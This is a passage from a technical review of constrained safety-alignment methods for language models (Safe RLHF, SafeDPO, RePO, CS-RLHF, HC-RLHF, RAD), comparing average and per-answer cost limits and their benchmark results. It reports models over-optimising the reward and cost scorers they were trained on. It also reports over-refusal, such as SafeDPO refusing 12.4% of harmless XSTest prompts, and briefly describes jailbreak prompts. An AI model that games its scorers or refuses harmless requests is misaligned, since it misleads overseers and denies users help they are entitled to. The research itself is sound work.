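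LARA still needs trained reward and cost models, and it generates 20 answers for each one it returns. Safe RLHF and SafeDPO do the computation for alignment once, during training, so LARA suits cases where the cost limit changes often or traffic is light.

### A judge that hardly noticed λ

Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, each from 1 to 10. It ranked the methods in broadly the same order, with Safe RLHF first and best-of-N about level with SafeDPO. But its ratings of best-of-N were nearly the same at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.0.

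They attribute this to the judge not separating helpfulness from harmlessness. Across all methods and multipliers, the judge's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scores. If a judge mixes help and harm into one impression of quality, its ratings would change little when λ trades one for the other. They therefore recommend the Beaver scorers for measuring the trade-off. GPT-4's two ratings also rose together in Du and colleagues' tests, which is independent evidence that such judges blend the two.

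The rival explanation is that λ changes the scorers' outputs more than it changes anything a reader would notice. Several findings support this, including that the same judge gave ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q higher harmlessness ratings as λ rose. So a judge that blends two qualities can evidently still detect a penalty on harm when the text changes enough. Choosing among 20 ordinary answers changes the text much less.

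The effect is also small. Raising λ from 0 to 0.605 changes the cost of an answer by 0.63 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators comparing two answers whose costs differ by that much would pick the safer one only 65% of the time. The accompanying fall in reward, at most 0.22, would be even harder to notice.

The correlation of 0.73 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools several methods, and a method that produces poor text may really be both less helpful and less safe. It doesn't show how the judge's ratings vary with λ within a single method.

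Cost scores can also depend on things that don't make an answer harmful. In an example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a user asks how to obtain sensitive information from government databases. The reply refuses and calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical", but a Safe RLHF cost model still rates it unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes this to sensitivity to keywords. If that is right, a higher λ would partly reward answers for avoiding alarming words.

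The paper's individual examples are better evidence of keyword sensitivity than its overall figures, which are harder to interpret. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the cost model classified only 94 as safe, while human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. A 91% rejection rate is hard to reconcile with the average cost of −11.64 that Liu and colleagues measured for Beaver-v1. A different threshold or a harder set of prompts could explain some of the discrepancy.

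In LARA's favour, the unified Beaver scorers were not used in the selection, yet their scores still changed when λ rose from 0 to 0.6. But they come from the same project as the data used to train LARA's scorers, so they may share its blind spots. For best-of-N, the rival explanation fits more of the evidence, although both could be partly true. Human raters could settle the question by comparing answers only for the prompts where λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 select different answers from the same 20.

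### Other sweeps, and a penalty that needs less tuning

Results also level off in sweeps that retrain the model. SACPO's harmlessness stopped improving above λ = 4, and MoCAN's predicted gains shrank steadily as λ rose. In Du and colleagues' sweep from 1 to 4, the primal-dual DPO models at λ = 2, 3 and 4 all scored better on PKU-SafeRLHF than nearly every rival except Beaver-v3 and P-SACPO, which was about level, so doubling λ from 2 to 4 made little difference to the ranking. Dai and colleagues had found a usable range for fixed coefficients in Safe RLHF, and values above or below it gave clearly worse results.

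Du and colleagues' adaptive run provides less evidence about the best multiplier. The multiplier λ started at 2, rose while the average cost was above the limit, and fell once it dropped below. Training stopped after 20 steps, too soon to show where λ would settle.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reduces the dependence on λ by changing the objective. Leaving out the drift penalty, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau,\,0\big)$$

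The ordinary Lagrangian keeps rewarding a model for lowering its cost after it has met the limit, so a λ that is too high makes the model overcautious. The new penalty disappears at the limit. In the example pair, with β = 1, τ = 0 and the drift penalty included, the Lagrangian meets the limit exactly only at λ = 0.341. With the new penalty, every λ above 0.341 gives the same ideal policy, which chooses A 40% of the time. This is because going over the limit gains at most 0.341 units of penalised reward per unit of cost, and any higher λ subtracts more than that.

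A developer then needs only a multiplier that is high enough, but how high depends on the scale of the scores. Training is also harder than the theory suggests, because the penalty switches on and off as the estimated average cost crosses the limit, so a very large λ produces abrupt updates. The method's developers still chose λ by trying several values.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model beat Safe RLHF by 602 wins to 503 on helpfulness and 677 to 455 on harmlessness, with the rest tied. They replaced both the cost model and the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. The new objective still limits only the average cost.

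## From a limit on the average to a limit on every answer, 2025 and 2026

When a limit applies only to the average cost, very safe answers can offset very harmful ones. Suppose a model gives four equally likely answers, with costs of −10, −6, −2 and 10. Their average is −2, so the model meets a cost limit of τ = 0, yet one answer in four is seriously harmful. The C-DPO model that met its limit probably also gave some seriously harmful answers, since its costs had an average of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70. Later methods either limit the cost of every answer or limit a different quantity.

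### How very safe answers offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model safer, but training with a penalty on each harmful answer reduced the number of unsafe answers.

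Whether a model meets an average limit also depends on the mix of prompts. The Beaver cost model assigns a cost of −10.75 to a friendly reply to "hello". Suppose a model's replies have this cost for every greeting and a cost of 20 for every dangerous request. If 30 of 100 prompts are dangerous and the rest are greetings, the average cost is about −1.5 and the model meets a limit of zero. If 40 are dangerous, the average is about 1.6 and the same model exceeds the limit.

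The best policy under an average limit also concentrates harm on the requests where harmful answers earn the most reward. Suppose two dangerous requests are equally common. For each, a refusal has reward 0 and cost −6, and a harmful answer has cost 6. The harmful answer earns a reward of 3 on the first request and 6 on the second. At λ = 0.4 and a small β, the best policy always refuses the first request and always complies with the second. Its average cost is zero, so it satisfies the constraint.

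### A penalty on each harmful answer

The Safe RLHF team had considered a limit on every answer before settling for an average, and Du and colleagues likewise call the stricter problem hard to solve with neural networks. Peng and colleagues approach it with rectified policy optimization (RePO), a reinforcement learning method that replaces the cost c with max(c, 0):

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c,0)\big]$$

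A safe answer now contributes zero instead of a negative number, so it can't cancel the cost of a harmful one. For the four costs above, the average inside the penalty is 2.5 instead of −2. In each batch, RePO trains on reward alone for the safe answers and on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for the unsafe ones.

Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a limit on every answer if λ always takes its worst-case value. That value is infinite whenever the model can still give a harmful answer. The average of max(c, 0) is never negative, so no policy can bring it strictly below a limit of zero, and the Slater condition fails. At any finite λ, the best policy still assigns some probability to harmful answers.

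### SafeDPO's closed-form optimum

SafeDPO reaches the same strict limit without a multiplier, a reward model or a cost model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from the requirement that c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model can give. They build it into the reward:

$$r_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y)\le 0\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The best policy is then the usual reweighted reference model, with weights of exp(r_c/β). Unsafe answers have a weight of zero, so the safe ones share all the probability, and a higher reward still gives a safe answer a larger weight. In the running example, answer A has a reward of 4 and a cost of 6, and answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. If there is also a third, safe answer with a reward of 3, the reference model gives all three equally often, and β is 1, then the best policy never gives A, gives B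 12% of the time and the third answer 88%.

The derivation assumes that the reference model gives a safe answer with probability at least δ > 0 on every prompt. This is a mild assumption, since a refusal is nearly always possible.

### Four combinations of safety labels

SafeDPO trains on pairs with a helpfulness label and a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer. It changes the pairs as follows, then runs DPO:

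| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep the helpfulness label |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep the helpfulness label |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap, so the safe answer is "chosen" |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard the pair |

Hard labels suit SafeDPO better than C-DPO. When one answer is safe and the other is not, the gap in r_c is infinite, so the safe answer should always be preferred. SafeDPO's theory therefore requires the log-ratio gap for these pairs to grow without limit, whereas such growth breaks the theory behind C-DPO. When both answers are safe, the human label is kept as a single draw from the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

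Discarding pairs with two unsafe answers avoids the problem Kumar and colleagues found in the harmlessness labels, where the "chosen" answer is often harmful too. But it can waste a lot of data. In the first round of Safe RLHF, 44% of the labelled pairs had two unsafe answers.

### The same order as r − λc

SafeDPO's ordering is a special case of the combined score r − λc. If c is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, unsafe answers score r − λ and safe answers score r. In a mixed pair, with one safe and one unsafe answer, if the unsafe answer is more helpful by 3 points, the label switches to the safe answer at λ = 3. Once λ exceeds the largest such gap in the data, hard labels based on the combined score mark the safe answer as preferred in every mixed pair, as SafeDPO does. Two safe answers are still ordered by reward.

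The two methods differ only on pairs with two unsafe answers. In these pairs λ cancels, so the more helpful answer still has the higher r − λc, whereas SafeDPO drops the pair. Both methods have the same ideal policy in the limit, because it gives both answers zero probability.

Although the order of the answers settles at a finite λ, the ideal policy never quite stops giving unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues prove that their total probability is at most ε when

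$$\lambda\;\ge\;(r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

If β = 1 and A and B have equal reference probabilities, λ = 7.6 reduces the chance of A to 1%, and λ = 16.8 reduces it to one in a million. A "very large" multiplier can therefore be fairly modest when cost is a yes/no label and the range of rewards is small.

### The offset Δ

SafeDPO has one setting that DPO lacks, an offset Δ ≥ 0 that applies only to mixed pairs. Write h for β times the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss on a mixed pair is

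$$-\log\sigma(h-\Delta)$$

and on a pair of safe answers it is the ordinary −log σ(h). Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the best policy, since that policy never gives an unsafe answer anyway.

In a real training run, however, Δ matters because it keeps the updates strong for longer. When h reaches 5, a mixed pair's training weight is 0.7% of its maximum if Δ = 0 and 99.3% if Δ = 10. With Δ = 10 and β = 0.1, the updates stay near full strength until the safe answer's odds relative to the unsafe one have grown by a factor approaching e¹⁰⁰.

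Kim and colleagues tried offsets (Δ) of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the share of safe answers was high at all of them. Helpfulness fell at Δ = 50, which they attribute to suppressing unsafe answers so strongly that the text degenerates.

They also added the offset to DPO trained on harmlessness labels. At Δ = 10, its share of safe answers rose from 76.8% to 93.9%, and its helpfulness score from 1.0 to 3.4. They call the gains from such additions modest and credit SafeDPO's results to the relabelling. But SafeDPO scored 97.2% and 4.9, so in this comparison the offset closed most of the gap between DPO and SafeDPO on both measures.

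### SafeDPO in experiments

The main experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and an Alpaca-7B model that Kim and colleagues had first fine-tuned on the same data. They set β to 0.1 and Δ to 10. On the test prompts, the unified Beaver cost model rated 97% of SafeDPO's answers safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them safe. The Beaver model rated 38.6% of answers safe for DPO trained on helpfulness labels. Removing the pairs with an unsafe preferred answer, without swapping any labels, raised this only to 50.5%. Across models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 95.5% and 97.9% of SafeDPO's answers were rated safe.

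Kim and colleagues also trained MoCAN and PeCAN with the public code. MoCAN's share of safe answers stayed between 40% and 50% as λ rose from 0.1 to 2.0. At λ = 2.0 its average cost was only 0.24, so a model almost at the limit of zero still gave unsafe answers half the time. PeCAN reached 91% safe answers at λ = 3.2, but its helpfulness score was 0.6 on a scale where the fine-tuned starting model scores 0 and DPO for helpfulness scores 10.

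An additional test gives direct evidence for the offsetting objection. Safe RLHF had a lower average cost than SafeDPO under the first-round Beaver cost model (−11.8 versus −7.7), but a higher share of its answers were unsafe (8.75% versus 4%).

The matching first-round reward model gave Safe RLHF a large lead in helpfulness, 10 against 1.3. The lead disappeared with the unified scorers, and Kim and colleagues conclude that Safe RLHF had over-optimised the scorers it trained on. C-DPO's results also come from first-round scorers, so they may reflect the same over-optimisation.

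Human raters saw little difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Five annotators judged two answers from each model to each of 100 questions. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the starting model. They rated 49.9% of SafeDPO's answers helpful, compared with 49.7% for Safe RLHF and 86.8% for the starting model. The raters were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, which favours a model that complies with dangerous requests. With 200 answers per method, the one-point gap in safety is well within sampling error. SafeDPO's main advantage over Safe RLHF here is its simplicity, although primal-dual DPO later did better than SafeDPO in Du and colleagues' comparison.

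SafeDPO's strictness had a cost on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. One harmless example asks how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. GPT-5.1 judged the answers:

| Method | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Full or partial refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, unsafe preferred answers filtered out | 26.5% | 0.4% |
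| DPO for harmlessness | 81.5% | 4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86% | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Kim and colleagues link the extra refusals to the limit on every answer, but the limit alone doesn't explain them. The ideal policy rules out only unsafe answers, so the limit doesn't require refusing a harmless question about a game. A more likely cause is that the network shares its weights across prompts, so suppressing answers to dangerous requests also affects answers to harmless requests that look similar. A large Δ may make this worse, and running XSTest at Δ = 0 would show by how much.

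### What yes/no labels leave out

SafeDPO does not use the three severity levels recorded in PKU-SafeRLHF, so it treats a slightly rude reply and working bomb instructions as equally unacceptable. It also drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe, so the model is not trained on which of two harms is worse.

The loss of detail matters most near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose one answer has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0.1, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of −0.1. SafeDPO ranks the second answer higher, while r − λc would do so only if λ were above 25. The BeaverTails annotators agreed on the safety label only about 82% of the time, so chance partly determines some labels on borderline answers. SafeDPO nevertheless trains as strongly on a borderline pair as on one with an obviously dangerous answer.

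The developer also has no cost limit to loosen if the model refuses too much. The line annotators draw between safe and unsafe replaces the multiplier, and moving that line means relabelling the data.

### CS-RLHF: a fixed penalty on violations

CS-RLHF, the method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, subtracts λ max(E[c] − τ, 0) from the average reward, so it penalises only violations of the average limit. It averages the costs before taking the maximum, whereas RePO takes the maximum for each answer and then averages. Safe answers can therefore still offset harmful ones in CS-RLHF, and the penalty for the four costs of −10, −6, −2 and 10 is zero.

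Its main theorem is that if rewards are at most R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the cost limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The proof assumes that the average reward of the best policy within the limit is not negative. If rewards can be negative, λ may need to be twice as large.

The developers used λ = 20. With a λ tuned between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, remained unsafe. At λ = 30, all the answers were safe according to the cost model, but many became less helpful. In theory, any λ above a threshold should give the same policy, so 30 should do no worse than 20.

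Noise in training could explain the difference. CS-RLHF estimates the average cost from one batch at a time. A policy whose average cost is exactly at the limit will exceed it by chance in roughly half the batches, and each time the full penalty applies. A higher λ pushes the average further below the limit. With one answer per batch, the penalty would be the same as RePO's.

CS-RLHF's published settings also raise doubts, because they list limits of −0.4 and −0.5 although its cost model gives scores between 0 and 1. If these limits are meant literally, no model could meet them, so the penalty would never switch off and training would use r − λc with a fixed λ. If the minus sign follows Safe RLHF's convention, the limits are 0.4 and 0.5, which a model could meet with nearly half its answers unsafe.

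The human comparisons between CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF changed the cost model and the penalty together, but an ablation separates them. Human evaluators judged the answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, an external set of harmful requests:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
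| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The new penalty raised safety by 10.5 points with the old cost model and by 20.5 points with the new one. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, ranked the four models in the same order. The new CS-RLHF cost model helped even though it is a safe-or-unsafe classifier, a type that Dai and colleagues had found to make a poor cost signal. It may have helped because its training data included many jailbreaks.

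### HC-RLHF: confidence in the average

HC-RLHF adds a margin to the average limit to allow for sampling error. Chittepu and colleagues train the model under

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c]+K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c]\le\tau$$

where the hats mark estimates from sampled answers, S is the standard deviation and δ is now the accepted chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. The factor K(δ) depends on the batch size B and the number n of prompts held back for the final test. For δ = 0.1 and large samples, it is roughly

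$$K\approx 1.3\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

The 1.3 is a threshold from Student's t-distribution, and it rises as δ falls. Chittepu and colleagues chose the scaling factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra weight makes up for checking the same training prompts many times, which would otherwise make a model look safer than it is.

The final test uses a t-test to put an upper bound on the average cost. The chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is then at most δ, provided that the sample average is roughly normal, future prompts resemble the test prompts, and the cost model's scores are correct.

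In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B at τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee but barely establishes it, since 30 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. All the models passed the final test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject a model that broke the limit.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, so low-cost answers can still offset high-cost ones. Suppose costs follow a bell curve with an average of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 10. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the average is about −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero even though 49% of its answers have a positive cost.

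The stricter training condition does more to reduce the spread. With batches of 64 and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.69, so a model with a standard deviation of 10 needs an average cost of −6.9. About 25% of its answers would then have a positive cost. But unusually safe answers also raise the standard deviation. A model whose answers all cost 0 meets the condition. If 10% of those answers improve to −10, the average falls to −1 but the standard deviation rises to 3, and the model no longer meets the condition.

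Training still learns λ as it goes. The new choices are δ and the two scaling factors.

### RAD: comparing whole cost distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the trained model's costs with the reference model's at every level, from the safest answers to the most harmful. RAD is based on first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the trained model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost.

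Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of a model's answers do not exceed, so that Q(0.9) marks the start of the most harmful tenth. RAD maximises reward, with the usual drift penalty, subject to

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The required improvement is κ, and the weights w(q) determine which part of the distribution counts most. Equal weights count all answers alike. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) counts only the most harmful answers, such as the worst quarter. Other weightings increase gradually towards the harmful end.

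This constraint does not by itself guarantee dominance. Suppose the reference model's answers have costs of −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the trained model's have costs of −10, −6, −2 and 10. The three lowest costs each fall by 4 and the highest rises by 4. The formula ignores increases, so the result with equal weights is 3, and it would still be 3 if the highest cost were 1,000. With all the weight on the worst quarter of answers, the result is 0 and the trained model fails the constraint.

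Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if no level gets worse, and say that any worsening typically shrinks towards zero as training converges. Limiting it directly would be a more obvious way to enforce dominance.

To train the model, RAD estimates both sets of cost levels from sampled answers and smooths the comparison so that it has a usable gradient. Each answer receives a bonus that grows as its cost falls and also depends on w(q). RAD still learns λ during training, so the developer's new choices are κ and w(q).

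The experiments tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, with three random seeds each. The reference model's average cost was about zero, so Safe RLHF was given a limit of τ = −10 to match κ = 10. The cost model used in training rated 97% of the CVaR model's answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Three weightings that put gradually more weight on more harmful answers reached 96%. Equal weights gave 92%, so the gain came from emphasising the most harmful answers rather than from comparing distributions alone.

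The CVaR model also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, even though it gave fewer unsafe answers. These measurements illustrate the offsetting objection. The CVaR model's reward-model scores for helpfulness were lower than Safe RLHF's, while those of the three gradual weightings were about the same as Safe RLHF's.

GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' answers to prompts from HarmBench, an adversarial set not used in training. The exponential weighting beat Safe RLHF in 28.0% of comparisons and lost in 19.9%, with the rest tied. CVaR won by less, 28.6% to 24.9%, and equal weights lost slightly more often than they won. This is modest evidence that giving the worst answers more weight also helps on new prompts.

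The table applies each rule to the example model with costs of −10, −6, −2 and 10. It uses τ = 0, K = 0.69, κ = 2 and the reference costs above:

| Rule | Value | Meets the rule? | What the developer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit | −2 | Yes | τ, and λ if training does not learn it |
| SafeDPO's limit on every answer | 10 at worst | No | Safety labels and Δ |
| CS-RLHF's penalty | 0 | Yes | A fixed λ and τ |
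| HC-RLHF's training condition | 3.2 | No | δ, the two scaling factors and τ |
| RAD with equal weights | 3 | Yes | κ and w(q) |
| RAD on the worst quarter | 0 | No | κ and w(q) |

### The case for average limits

Limits on average cost have a mathematical advantage over some of these alternatives. Average cost is linear in the answer probabilities, so mixing two policies that meet the limit gives another that meets it. This convexity supports the strong duality argument and the search for a single good λ. HC-RLHF's training condition is not convex, because mixing answers of cost 0 with answers of cost −10 can violate it. RAD's constraint is not convex either, because it requires a convex function to be large enough. SafeDPO's strict limit is also convex.

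Averages are also easier to check. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, scoring 4,000 independent answers gives the average cost to within about 0.3. But no sample can show that every answer is safe, and even 3,000 safe answers in a row are consistent with an unsafe rate of 0.1%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* adds that enforcing a limit on each answer would make training brittle, because training would depend on the worst violation.

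Unlike a yes/no rule, an average also allows for degrees of harm. A developer may accept a slightly risky answer to a medical question if it is much more useful than a refusal, while still heavily penalizing dangerous instructions.

Most of these advantages remain if one still limits the average but replaces the cost c with max(c, 0), as RePO does, and sets the limit slightly above zero. Negative costs then no longer offset positive ones. The limit is still linear and easy to estimate, and it still counts severe harm more than mild harm. Some policies now lie strictly within the limit, so a finite multiplier exists.

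For answers A and B with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, limiting the average of max(c, 0) to 0.3 gives λ = 0.99 and allows A only 5% of the time. The ordinary limit of zero on the average of c allowed it 40% of the time. C-DPO and MoCAN could make this change without an extra model by replacing each negative cost with zero before computing r − λc. A very safe answer could then no longer offset the cost of a harmful one, but harmless prompts would still lower the average, so the choice of prompts would still matter.
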